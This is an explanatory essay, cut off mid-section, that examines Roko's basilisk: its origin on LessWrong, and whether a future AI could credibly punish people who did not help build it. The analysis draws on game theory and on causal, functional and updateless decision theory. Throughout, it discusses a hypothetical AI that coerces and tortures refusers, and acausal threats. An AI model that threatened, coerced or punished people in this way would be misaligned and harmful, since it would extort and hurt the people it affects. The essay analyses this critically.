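# Can fear of a future AI give people a rational reason to build it?

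## The argument and the ideas it uses

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence. In its most familiar form, its conclusion is that anyone who learns that an immensely powerful AI might one day exist has a selfish reason to help build it, because the AI might later punish those who knew of it and did not help. A user called Roko first posted the argument on 23 July 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, ethics and the future of AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. The basilisk is a monster of European legend whose glance kills. The name stuck because the AI supposedly endangers only people who have heard of it.

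### What Roko wrote

Roko's post "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" was about people who donated to the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) that worked on making future AI safe. A day earlier, Roko had written about how hard these donors found it to give as much as they thought right without neglecting the people they loved. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* (2021) has the longest extracts from the later post. The article is hostile to LessWrong but quotes Roko directly at the key point.

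Suppose the arrival of superhuman AI goes well, and a single benevolent system ends up in charge of the world. Roko suggested that this system might have committed itself to punishing everyone who had known about existential risks (risks of human extinction or equally permanent ruin) but "didn't give 100% of their disposable incomes" to reducing them. Donors who foresaw the punishment would give more, which would make the good outcome more likely.

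In Roko's original version, unlike the later ones, the AI is benevolent and its victims are its own supporters. In RationalWiki's reconstruction, its motive is to save lives. More than 150,000 people die every day, so the sooner an AI able to prevent those deaths arrived, the more people it would save. A strict utilitarian, who judges acts only by the total good and harm they do, might accept the torture of some people to speed up its arrival. People who had ignored the subject would live in plenty. Roko limited the torture to a portion of those already working on the problem, "say, the least generous half", and added that anyone who worried about the possibility became a more likely target. He called this unjust and thought it was the kind of injustice a utilitarian would commit.

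The "trick" of the title was a cheap way to meet the AI's demand. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. A donor who bought a lottery ticket and firmly resolved to give away any winnings would therefore win in some branch, and so would have done what the AI demanded. A commenter asked Roko whether he was really doing this, and he answered "sure".

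Roko was arguing against building an AI based on coherent extrapolated volition. This was Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better, and then pursue that. Roko feared that such an AI would blackmail people, and he concluded that nobody should make one. Rob Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, recalls a commenter objecting that threats of torture would sooner bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates than bring in donations. Roko agreed, writing, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted a different design that could not punish people who were trying to reduce the risk.

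Bensinger attributes the confusion to a point of logic. "If people build this AI, it will torture those who did not help" is a conditional statement, and by itself it is not a reason to help build the AI or to stop it from being built. Roko used it as a reason to stop. He also had to explain why he had told anyone, since on his theory an AI cannot threaten people who have never thought of it. A commenter on Bensinger's post answered for him that somebody else would have thought of the idea eventually, and an early warning left more time to change the design.

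### From funding safety to building the machine

Most people since then have met a different argument, in which the AI demands that people help build it instead of funding risk reduction, and the threat is a reason to go ahead rather than to stop. IFLScience quotes Roko's sentence about donors and disposable incomes, then extends the threat to anyone who knew about the future AI and failed to act. By 2018, in The Conversation, the choice was to help create the AI, which would make humans obsolete, or to risk eternal punishment. The AI in the blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) coerces people into building a benevolent AI by threatening to torture clones of them. In The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux*, the reader is enslaved for life to a being that does not yet exist. In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), the wise course is to help bring the AI about.

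Bensinger blames RationalWiki for the popular misreading of Roko. Its editors wrote their account while LessWrong's members could not discuss the subject on their own site. They described the basilisk as an argument people used to solicit donations, and other outlets copied them, but Bensinger found no one who cited an actual example. He was defending the forum, so his account needs outside support. Even RationalWiki supports his central point, since it reports that Roko wanted to replace the design. The popular version might still be a good argument, and it is the one to test here because only that version concludes that people should build the AI.

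Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and its comments within four hours, saying it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He then banned the topic for about five years, which made it famous. Outsiders took the ban as proof that LessWrong believed Roko. Yudkowsky later explained that he had thought the argument wrong, because an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing and no human knows enough about such an AI to be open to its blackmail. But he had feared that some repaired variant might work, and saw no good in spreading it. According to Bensinger, other commenters promptly rejected Roko's points, and Gwern, a prominent member, thought that only a few people took them very seriously. However, RationalWiki reports that some commenters complained that merely reading the post had put them in danger, and one reader replied to Bensinger that many members, though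 unpersuaded by Roko's version, had found something similar plausible.

### The argument step by step

The punisher is the imagined AI. A contributor is someone who makes a sacrifice to help bring it into existence, and a refuser is someone who knows of the threat but does not make that sacrifice. The popular argument is as follows.

1. The punisher may one day exist.
2. Once it exists, it would want to have been created sooner, or with less risk of never existing at all.
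3. It could find out who the refusers were, and could reach them with punishment.
4. It would follow through: it would actually punish the refusers after they had refused.
5. People alive today can foresee this.
6. For each person who foresees it, contributing is therefore the best choice.
7. So people will contribute, and the punisher will come to exist.

Some of these premises rest on unstated assumptions. The AI could reach refusers easily enough if they are still alive when it arrives. For those who have died, the usual answer is that the AI would simulate them and punish the simulation. RationalWiki doubts that the data needed for an accurate copy would survive, and notes that this threat would trouble only people who regard the copy as themselves.

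The future AI has a reason to punish only if people foresee the punishment and act to avoid it, and people have a reason to act only if they expect the AI to punish. An ordinary extortionist can strengthen a weak threat by sending a second letter, but the AI cannot do this because it does not exist yet.

Let *c* be what a person gives up by contributing, *L* the loss that punishment would inflict, and *q* the probability that the punisher follows through against someone who refuses. The claim that contributing is each person's best choice depends on how these compare. Someone who cares only about these losses should contribute only if *qL* is greater than *c*. A huge *L* can make up for a tiny *q*, so the argument resembles Pascal's wager, the case for believing in God because so much is at stake.

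The last step is a prediction about behaviour, and it could come true even if the advice in step 6 is bad. Frightened people sometimes act without good reason. If enough of them helped build the punisher, it would become more likely to exist, and the next person would have more to fear. The prediction could also fail even if the reasoning is sound, because nearly everyone might ignore it.

The conclusion depends on all of these steps, so the following sections test each in turn, starting with follow-through. They use a few ideas from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational.

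### Threats, credibility and commitment

A threat is a declared or foreseen policy of harming someone unless they do what the threatener wants. A man makes a threat when he tells a shopkeeper to pay him fifty pounds a week or he will break her windows. If he instead proposes to clean the windows for fifty pounds, he is making an offer, and if she declines, she is no worse off than if he had never come in. If he tells her that the frames are rotten and the glass will fall out in the next storm, he is giving a warning, because he would not bring about that harm to change her mind.

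The basilisk is a threat in this sense, because the AI would punish people for refusing to help. The ordinary case for spending money on AI safety is a warning, because a badly designed AI might do terrible damage and would harm people equally whether or not they had donated.

A threat is credible when its target has good reason to expect the threatener to carry it out if defied. Parents sometimes threaten to turn the car round and cancel a holiday if their children keep quarrelling. The children know that their parents have paid for the holiday and want it too, so they go on quarrelling. They doubt their parents' willingness to turn round when the moment comes, though not their ability to do it.

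Commitment addresses that doubt. A commitment is anything that binds an agent to an act it would otherwise not want to perform when the time comes. For example, a shop owner whose safe has a time lock cannot open it for an armed robber, even if he wants to. This commitment protects the target of a threat, but a threatener can use one too. In Roko's scenario, the AI "may have precommitted" to punish. The scenario depends on this because, without such a commitment, the AI would not want to carry out the punishment when the time came.

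### Equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

Two drivers approaching each other on an unmarked road pass safely if both keep left or if both keep right. Each of these patterns is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only his own. The drivers are in a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do, so more than one outcome can be stable. Contributing to the punisher may be similar. Someone who contributes while billions refuse probably changes nothing, but someone who refuses while everyone else contributes could be punished.

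The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of an equilibrium that is bad for everyone in it. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does: $15 instead of $10 if the other cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other defects. So two players who each reason correctly about their own payoffs will both defect and get $1 each, although they would have gotten $10 each if both had cooperated.

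If a player faces an exact copy of himself, the two will reason identically and make the same move, so they will get $10 each if they cooperate or $1 each if they defect. Cooperating seems like the obvious choice, but causal decision theory (CDT) recommends defecting. CDT is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Neither copy's move causally affects the other's, so defecting adds to the player's own winnings whatever the copy does.

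### Newcomb's problem and choices that someone has predicted

The disagreement is sharpest in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. A being called Omega, which predicts people's choices almost perfectly, presents a player with two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Omega has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both.

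CDT favours taking both boxes, because the player's choice can't change what is already in them, and together they always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Yet people who reason this way nearly always leave with $1,000, while people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1 million. If Omega is right 99 times in 100, those who take one box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000. Taking one box has the higher average as long as Omega is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

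Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), favours taking one box. Under FDT, a person should choose as if determining the output of their decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Omega had to work out what the player's decision procedure would produce, so a player who chooses one box also determines the result of that earlier calculation, much as a player who cooperates with his copy determines what the copy does. When Roko wrote, LessWrong users were discussing timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier and unfinished version of FDT.

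A related idea is the updateless agent, which follows the policy that looked best before it learned its present situation, including the fact that it exists. Suppose both of Omega's boxes are made of glass, and Omega puts in the million only for players who would leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing what is in both boxes. An updateless player sees both sums and takes only the million, because players with that policy are the ones who find a million there. This matters for the basilisk because an updateless AI might punish people even when punishing them could no longer do any good, if a policy of punishing had looked best beforehand.

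These theories allow for an unusual kind of bargain, called acausal trade. The LessWrong explainer *Acausal Trade* describes two agents that cannot send each other anything or affect each other in any way, perhaps because one of them lies in the other's future. They may still take account of each other if each can guess what the other is like. An acausal threat is the hostile version. It works only because the target predicts the threatener, who sends no message to the target and has no causal influence on it. For example, a landowner might plant an orchard because he foresees that descendants not yet born would strip his name from the house if he left them bare fields. They have told him nothing, so he is acting only on his own prediction.

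Roko's argument needs a threat of this kind, and it requires a human being to predict a superhuman mind that nobody has built. Writers on the basilisk often compare this with Newcomb's problem, but the roles there are reversed, since Omega is a superhuman mind predicting a human being. Accepting FDT also doesn't commit anyone to giving in to the threat. In the blackmail example in *Functional Decision Theory*, the FDT agent would refuse to pay, and a blackmailer who can foresee that leaves her alone.

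### Two motives that look similar

People have other reasons to hurry AI along, and some of them also involve fear. A government may pay for a powerful AI because it fears what a hostile state would do with one. That fear would be just as strong if the government knew for certain that no AI would ever care who had helped to build it, whereas the basilisk argument depends on the AI caring about this. Racing a rival also raises no puzzle about the future influencing the past, since the rival already exists and is working on AI now.

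Hope of reward is closer to the basilisk, because here too the AI looks back and sorts people by what they did. But it makes an offer, so someone who declines loses nothing he would otherwise have had. A commenter on Bensinger's post imagined possible AIs bidding against one another for human help. One would threaten refusers and also reward contributors, a rival would offer the same terms for only a token payment, and the most attractive would make no threats and just reward those who helped it. He reasoned that if people backed the best terms, the generous AI would win and the basilisk would never get built. Another commenter replied that an AI bidding for support can promise anything and need not keep its word. This is a good objection, and it applies to punishments as much as rewards, since the AI would deliver either only after it had received the help it needed.

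## Why an AI that already exists would have no reason to punish

An AI that is deciding whether to punish people who refused to help build it already exists, and punishing them cannot change whether they helped. According to LessWrong's reference page on the basilisk, commenters raised this objection to Roko at the time, saying that such an AI would by default see the torture as a waste of resources. The objection is strong, but it depends on the AI's goals and on whether anyone has committed it in advance to punishing refusers.

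### A game with two moves

Suppose a person moves first. If she contributes, she loses 1 (*c*), the AI gains 10 (*b*), and the game ends. If she refuses, the AI can either punish her, in which case she loses 5 (*L*) and the AI loses 1 (*k*), or leave her alone, in which case both get 0. Here *b* is the AI's gain from one more contributor, and *k* is its loss from punishing one refuser.

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means starting at the end. After a refusal, the AI gets −1 if it punishes and 0 if it doesn't, so it doesn't punish. The person can work this out before she moves. She expects to lose 1 by contributing and nothing by refusing, so she refuses. The AI ends up with 0, although it would have had 10 if she had believed it would punish her.

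The 10 and the 5 make no difference to this result. If her help had been worth a million to the AI, it would still face a choice between −1 and 0 once she had refused. A worse punishment wouldn't make the threat work either, because she has nothing to fear from a punishment that the AI won't carry out. She doesn't need to be certain that it won't. With these numbers, contributing is the better choice only if she thinks the chance that the AI would punish her for refusing is above one in five.

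But the game also has an equilibrium in which the threat succeeds. The table shows the results for each combination of the person's two choices and the AI's two possible plans, with the person's result first.

| | AI plans to punish a refusal | AI plans never to punish |
|---|---|---|
| Person contributes | −1, 10 | −1, 10 |
| Person refuses | −5, −1 | 0, 0 |

The game has a Nash equilibrium in which the person refuses and the AI never punishes, as backward induction would suggest. It has another in which the person contributes and the AI plans to punish refusal, because neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If the person switched to refusing, her payoff would fall from −1 to −5. If the AI switched to never punishing, it would still get 10, because she would still contribute.

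The economist Reinhard Selten devised a stricter test than Nash equilibrium, one that rules out equilibria resting on empty threats. A subgame is whatever remains of a game after a given move. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if each player's plan is the best one available in every subgame, including those the players never reach. Once someone has refused to contribute, the AI does better by leaving that person alone, so an equilibrium in which people contribute to avoid punishment is not subgame perfect. It is a Nash equilibrium only because the AI never has to carry out its threat if nobody refuses.

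Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, analyses a business rivalry with the same structure. A challenger decides whether to enter a market, and the firm already there decides whether to fight or give way. The firm would like to keep the challenger out by announcing that it will fight, but once the challenger has entered, fighting would leave the firm worse off than giving way. Osborne also asks how a challenger who always stays out could know what the firm would do. In ordinary life, somebody occasionally enters by mistake or as an experiment, and everyone sees how the firm responds. Nobody can learn how a future AI would respond that way, because no AI has yet faced people who refused to help build it. People can only work out what it would have reason to do once it existed.

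The result therefore depends on the AI's preferences. If the AI lost nothing at all by punishing, it would be indifferent after a refusal, and both equilibria would be subgame perfect. A very powerful AI might lose almost nothing. But indifference is not a reason to punish, and if the AI had any better use for the same resources, it would prefer not to. In Roko's original version, the loss would be substantial, because the AI is benevolent and would count its victims' suffering as a loss. If it gave the person's welfare the same weight as she does, it would lose 6 instead of 1 by punishing her.

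The AI would also be better off bluffing. In a 2014 Reddit thread reproduced on LessWrong, Yudkowsky points out that a blackmailing AI would much prefer people to believe in the threat without its having to use any resources to carry it out. A human extortionist who bluffs may get caught, because a shopkeeper who refuses to pay and finds her windows unbroken will tell her neighbours. The AI runs no such risk with people who made their choice before it existed, because they can't find out that it was bluffing and then go back and refuse.

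### If the AI exists, it did not need the refuser

In the game, the AI moves after a person refuses to help build it, but this can happen only if other people build it anyway. If the project depended on her, her refusal would mean that no AI existed to punish her. If the project was certain to succeed without her, the AI could punish her, but her help would have made no difference to whether it existed. So the more the project depends on a person's help, the less reason she has to fear punishment for refusing.

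Most people fall between these extremes, since their help would make the AI slightly more likely or bring it slightly sooner. Roko's version relies on both effects. But *q* is still the chance that the AI comes to exist after a refusal, multiplied by the chance that it then punishes. If the first is 30 per cent and the second is 50 per cent, *q* is 15 per cent, which is too low to make contributing worthwhile in the game above.

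The gain from one person's help may also be tiny. The novelist Charles Stross, whose objection appears in *Roko's basilisk*, considered an AI that grows out of a simple "seed" program by repeatedly improving itself. He argued that people alive today would have only a remote part in its existence, and compared blaming them for its late arrival to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having a child.

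### A plan that stops being worth carrying out

The punisher is an unusual case of a common problem. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that governments face this problem even when they are well informed and want only the public good. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. If people believed that it would never build dams there, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses are there, dams are worth the money. People expect this, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams.

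Patents raise the same problem with a promise instead of a threat. A government encourages inventors by promising them a temporary monopoly. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so the government has a reason to break its word. Inventors who expected that would put less effort into inventing.

Economists call such plans time-inconsistent, because the plan that is best at the outset is no longer the best choice later. Kydland and Prescott define a consistent policy as one that is best in each period, given what people have already decided and that later policies will be chosen in the same way. They use a two-period model to show why a consistent policy can give a worse result than the best overall plan. Let *x*₁ be what people do in the first period, π₂ the policy in the second, and *S* what the government wants to maximize. People look ahead, so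 *x*₁ depends partly on what they expect π₂ to be. The best overall plan accounts for this effect, ∂*x*₁/∂π₂, and for how the change in *x*₁ affects *S*. A government choosing π₂ in the second period treats *x*₁ as fixed, so it ignores the effect.

The two approaches agree only if people's early choices don't respond to the expected policy, or if those choices make no difference to *S*. The basilisk argument assumes that people do respond and that their help matters to the AI. If so, punishing might be the AI's best plan before people choose whether to help, but not its best choice afterward.

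Greater intelligence wouldn't give the AI a reason to punish. Kydland and Prescott stress that their policymakers weigh the whole future correctly. But nothing makes them consider how expectations of their policy affected people in the past. A more intelligent AI would see even more clearly that the refusals to build it could no longer be changed.

Governments can avoid this problem by fixing rules in advance. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the example of a rule that forbids flood relief whatever happens. The economist Henderson suggests that the US Constitution, with independent judges to enforce it, can be seen as a similar remedy. These rules work because somebody makes them before the homeowners or inventors decide what to do. The AI does not yet exist when people decide whether to build it, so it cannot make a rule for itself beforehand.

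### How an agent that does not exist might be bound

The classic account of commitment is in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) by the economist Thomas Schelling. He argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

Burning bridges is one such case. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. This helps the army because the enemy can see the burned bridge before deciding whether to attack. But even if the punisher committed itself in its first second, people would already have decided whether to help build it. Its commitment might influence people who were still alive and could still help it, but that would be an ordinary threat from an existing AI and would give no one a reason to have built it.

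An agent can also make a threat credible without removing its own options. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as commitment devices, and warns that some abilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce. An AI might eventually be much better than people at making binding commitments. But a commitment device would help the basilisk argument only if it gave the AI a reason to punish people for what they did before it existed.

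An AI could have a reason to punish if it wanted a reputation for punishing. A moneylender who breaks a debtor's arm may get nothing more from that debtor, but his other customers will pay on time. Likewise, an AI that expected to make demands of people in the future might punish past refusers to show what happens to those who refuse. It would do this after coming into existence, and only if it expected to gain more than *k* from the fear it caused.

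Selten's chain-store paradox shows a weakness in this kind of reasoning. In it, a chain with shops in twenty towns faces a possible competitor in each town in turn. A price war against the first competitor would lose money but might frighten off the rest. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* starts with the last town, where there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain accepts the competitor whatever it did before. Since everyone knows this, a price war in the nineteenth town cannot frighten the twentieth competitor, and the chain accepts the competitor there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

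Selten did not think that well-informed people would behave like this. The reasoning also fails if nobody knows which town will be the last, or if competitors suspect that the chain enjoys a fight. Reputation can therefore give someone a reason to carry out a real threat, but it gives little reason to carry out this one. In Roko's scenario, a single AI rules the world and has no rivals to impress. It never made a demand of the refusers, so leaving them alone would not break its word. If it wanted its subjects to fear it, punishing people who had disobeyed its actual orders would teach a clearer lesson. A new revolutionary regime may have more to gain by punishing those who stood aside, because its hold on power is still uncertain.

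Delegation means handing a decision to someone who will want to carry it out. For example, a landlord who can't bring himself to evict families might hire an agent who earns a fee for every eviction. The AI would have to appoint its agent before people chose whether to help, but it wouldn't exist yet. Once it exists, it has no more reason to appoint someone to punish refusers than to punish them itself. A seed AI that still needed human help could try to commit its more powerful successor to punishing refusers, but people would then be dealing with an existing machine that they might still be able to switch off.

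A desire for revenge would change the game by changing the AI's payoffs. Suppose the AI values revenge on a refuser at 2, and punishing lowers its payoff by 1. It then gains a net 1 by punishing and 0 by doing nothing. The person can foresee that it would punish, so she contributes, and the equilibrium is now subgame perfect. Logic doesn't determine what an agent wants, so a perfectly logical AI could want revenge, although *Roko's basilisk* objects that a purely logical being would not seek it.

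An AI could not give itself a taste for punishing people before it existed, and afterwards it would have no reason to want one. The taste might arise by accident while people were developing the AI, but it would make contributing worthwhile only if the AI wanted to hurt people who knew about it and did not help, and to spare those who did. An AI that hated everyone would hurt contributors as well, and one that resented having been made would hurt its makers first. Such a specific desire would be a strange accident, and it is easier to imagine someone putting it there on purpose.

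### Punishment installed by the builders

Unlike the AI, its builders are alive before it exists, so they can tell people what they intend to make and try to give it a lasting desire to punish people who refuse to help build it. If they succeed, *k* is below zero and the AI will punish them even though it can no longer change what anyone did. This way of rescuing the premise has the fewest obstacles in principle. But it requires builders who want the AI to punish people, and fear alone doesn't explain why they would.

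Someone designing a machine they fear can leave out the part that frightens them. Yudkowsky made this point in a Reddit comment quoted in *Roko's basilisk*. He wrote that he had never expected any design for a benevolent AI to torture people who hadn't helped it, and that if he had, he "would just build a different AI instead". Roko had drawn much the same conclusion.

Backward induction supports Yudkowsky. We can add a move to the game in which the builders decide, just before they switch the AI on, whether to include the punishment. By then, they have already received all the help they will get, so they face the same time inconsistency as the AI, only a little earlier. Including the punishment would bring in no more help. It would take extra work and give an extremely powerful system the goal of hurting people, which a mistake could turn against the builders themselves. So they leave it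 out, and people who can foresee this have no reason to contribute.

Yudkowsky's answer depends on the builder being free to choose the design, and an employee on a large project may not be. A frightened programmer might believe that his colleagues will include the punishment and that the finished AI will treat anyone who objected as a refuser. He might then keep quiet, or even write the code himself. His colleagues might be doing the same because they are afraid of him. All of them would prefer a harmless AI, but none dares to be the first to say so. This coordination game could in principle produce a punisher that nobody wanted, though a few frank conversations might be enough to end it.

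Fear of a rival project is a weaker reason to build an AI that punishes. If another team seems likely to build one, a frightened team can try to stop them or try to finish a harmless AI first. Copying the punishment into its own design protects nobody. The team might think that threats would bring in the money it needs to win the race, but then it would be using the punishment to recruit people, and it would still have to explain why it would keep the punishment after the race was over.

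Builders would be confused if they thought that the punisher was coming whatever they did, and that leaving out the punishment would only mark them as refusers. If their design determines what the AI will do, leaving out the punishment means that there will be no punisher. Otherwise, including it achieves nothing.

Resentment is a more plausible motive. People who have given up their savings for a cause are often angry with those who did not help, and may be willing to pay to see those people suffer. That anger may last after the contributions have come in, so it could lead builders to install a punishment that no longer served any purpose. They would then be acting out of anger, even if fear had led them to contribute.

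Builders may also be unable to control their AI's goals. They could then create a punisher by accident, and Yudkowsky could not be sure of building a different AI instead. His advice would become a reason not to build one until people knew how to control it. Builders who want a punisher would have the same problem. They could not promise contributors that the AI would spare them, and without that promise there is little point in contributing.

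### When living people could make the threat

A group of living people could make a real threat of this kind without any puzzle about the future influencing the past. Suppose a rich company announces that it is building an AI that will take control of the world's economy. It publishes a list of those who have paid to support the project and says that the AI will seize everyone else's property. The company is extorting people by threatening them now with what the AI will do, and it intends to be there when the AI arrives.

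For its threat to be credible, the company needs a realistic chance of building such an AI before someone stops it. It must be able to make the AI identify those who paid and spare them. It must also convince people that it won't drop the punishment after taking their money. A contract wouldn't convince them, because a court will not enforce an agreement to commit extortion. The company might publish the design and lock it into hardware that it cannot alter, or hand the final decision to loyal followers who hate those who refused to pay.

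Even then, the commitment would have to hold after the AI arrived. A constitution binds later governments because judges and officials are still there to enforce it. Once an AI controlled the world, there might be nobody who could make it keep a rule it didn't care about. The AI itself would have to want to punish people, or it might remove the rule.

These doubts lower the value of paying. Suppose the company has a one in ten chance of success, and a one in two chance of going through with the punishment if it succeeds. Then *q* is 5 per cent, and paying makes sense only if the loss from punishment is more than twenty times the payment. In the original game, the loss is only five times the payment. Someone who risked losing everything she owned by refusing a small payment might still decide to pay.

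The people the company threatens can also fight back. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, describes coercion as exploiting an enemy's wants and fears, and notes that a threat's credibility depends partly on how much the enemy can hurt in return. The company is most vulnerable while it still needs donations. Its announcement gives everyone it threatens a reason to stop it, and a more convincing announcement gives them a stronger reason. The police could arrest its directors, and a government could seize its computers.

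A government that was building the AI would be much harder to stop. But it can already tax people and imprison those who don't pay, so it has little need to threaten them with a machine that doesn't exist yet. Its citizens might have good reason to obey, but they would fear the government rather than the AI, and they would gain nothing by obeying if the government fell before the AI was finished.

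### What follow-through would require

For the premise of follow-through to hold, the AI must come into existence despite the refusals. Then either something outside its control must force it to punish the refusers, or punishing them must be worth more to it than leaving them alone. It might value punishment because there are others it wants to frighten, or because someone gave it a desire to punish. It must also spare the contributors. Finally, people must be able to know enough of this in advance for it to affect their choice, since a punishment that nobody had good reason to expect would be cruel without helping the AI.

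Alternatively, the AI might not decide by comparing −1 with 0. In the thread that LessWrong reproduces, Yudkowsky stated the objection in terms of causal decision theory, under which punishment is pointless because the future cannot cause the past. He added that most challenges to the standard verdict on the prisoner's dilemma implicitly challenge this objection too. An AI that rejected causal decision theory might punish because people had predicted that it would.

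## Threats to people who live before the threatener exists

A future AI seems to have a motive to punish under functional decision theory (FDT) that it lacks under causal decision theory (CDT). The AI cannot change the past, but if people in the past predicted what it would do and acted on that prediction, an AI that follows FDT may treat their choices as depending on its own decision. The usual illustration is a story about two agents, Alice and Bob.

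### Alice and the later agent Bob

Suppose Alice is deciding today whether to leave a large sum of money to Bob, a program that will start running only after she has chosen. Bob would like her to leave it. Alice is certain that he will run one day, and she has an exact copy of his code. If the code makes him treat her well if she left the money and hurt her if she didn't, she can read this and has a reason to pay. This would be an acausal threat.

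Whether Bob's code would do this depends on how he makes decisions. If Bob follows causal decision theory (CDT), he would leave Alice alone, as backward induction suggests. She sees this in his code and keeps her money.

A Bob who follows FDT could reason as follows.

1. Alice used the code to work out what Bob would do if he found no money.
2. To do that, she had to go through the same procedure that Bob is going through now, so her answer must match his.
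3. If the procedure ends in punishment, she foresaw punishment and paid. If it ends in mercy, she foresaw mercy and kept the money.
4. Bob prefers to be paid, so the procedure ends in punishment.

In this story Alice simply gives in to whatever she foresees, although she might do better with a policy of refusing.

*Functional Decision Theory* explains the match in step 2 by comparing it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, both will show 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence, which two systems have when they compute the same function. A coincidence, such as both calculators being pink, is not enough, because one would still be pink if the other had been green.

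An FDT agent has a reason to punish only if people's choices depend on what it would actually decide. This rules out some arguments for the basilisk that rely on a correlation between punishment and contributions. Suppose that vengeful societies tend to produce both frightened contributors and vengeful AIs. AIs that punish would then have had more contributors, on average, than AIs that don't. But an AI in such a society would have had no fewer contributors if it had decided not to punish, because the contributors were responding to the society around them.

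### The case for influence without causation

There is a good argument that a choice can matter in places it does not affect. Imagine two copies of a computer program in identical rooms, light years apart, each with a whiteboard and exactly the same inputs. Whatever one copy writes, the other writes too, so a copy offered $10 million to make the two boards differ would fail.

Causal decision theory's advice to defect against a copy of yourself in the prisoner's dilemma seems foolish because the theory compares your options while holding the copy's choice fixed. The comparison therefore includes a case in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, which cannot happen.

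Defenders of CDT have a reply in Newcomb's problem, where the player does not face a copy. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise the player to take both boxes, whatever was in it. On this view, Omega is rewarding people for being irrational. The player may wish that Omega had expected her to take one box, but taking only one now would just lose her $1,000.

Even if the argument about the copies is right, the link between their choices weakens as they become less alike. If one copy sees a light that means the other has already chosen, their inputs differ and they may reason differently. The link between ordinary people is weaker still. Someone might vote in the hope that people who think like her will vote too, but few people reason this way when deciding whether to vote. A human and a superhuman AI have much less in common than two voters do.

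Accepting this kind of influence does not make an agent generally inclined to keep promises or carry out threats. If someone fills both of Newcomb's boxes without predicting anything, an FDT agent takes both. In a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, the agent defects, because the rock's move does not depend on the agent's. Likewise, if Alice would have made the same choice whatever Bob's code said, Bob should not punish her, because he would gain nothing by it.

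### Reasoning as if one did not exist

Another problem with Bob's reasoning is that he already knows the money is missing when he decides whether to punish. He can count the benefit of frightening Alice into paying only if he sets that knowledge aside. An AI that punished people for not helping to create it would also have to set aside the knowledge that it exists.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates FDT into two parts. One is a different notion of causality, in which a decision affects accurate predictions of it. The other is updatelessness, which means sticking to the policy that looked best beforehand. The copies need only the first part, because they choose without having learned anything about each other's move. Someone could therefore accept the argument about the copies and still think Bob has no reason to punish.

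Evidential decision theory favours the act that a person would be gladdest to learn she had chosen. It recommends cooperating with a copy of oneself, since cooperating is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. But it does not recommend paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle that *Functional Decision Theory* discusses at length. A man is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city only if she believes that he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive, and she can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Once he is safe, he gains nothing by paying. Causal and evidential decision theory both advise him to keep the money, so the driver sees that he won't pay and leaves him to die. An agent who followed functional decision theory would pay, and so would probably get the ride.

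When Bob has a list of refusers, his position is like the hitchhiker's in the city. If he carried out his threat, he would be accepting a loss because of a prediction that somebody had already made. If he followed evidential decision theory, he would look at the list and do nothing.

Suppose that an AI has a 50 per cent chance of coming to exist if it would spare people who refused to build it, and a 51 per cent chance if it would punish them. Existing is worth 1,000 to it, and punishing would reduce that value by 10. If it sets aside the knowledge that it exists, it values a policy of mercy at 0.50 × 1,000, or 500, and a policy of punishing at 0.51 × 990, or 504.9, so punishing looks better. If it takes its existence as given, it compares 1,000 with 990 and has no reason to punish. It therefore has a reason to punish only if it still counts the extra percentage point in its chance of existing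 when it already knows that it exists.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) offers a way to make sense of this. An agent that chooses whole policies acts as if it cannot tell whether it is really seeing something or is only part of someone else's prediction. So when Bob finds that Alice has refused, he acts as if he might be the Bob she is imagining, whose decision to punish could still frighten her. This reasoning is more plausible when Alice has Bob's complete code than when she has a vague idea of a cruel machine.

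### Is it reasonable to be updateless about one's own existence?

Updateless agents do well in many puzzles. In Newcomb's problem with glass boxes, an agent who takes both boxes will almost always find the million missing. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out that even a CDT agent would accept a binding commitment, before seeing the boxes, to take only one if the million is there, because this would raise its expected winnings to $990,010. An updateless agent gets the same benefit without binding itself.

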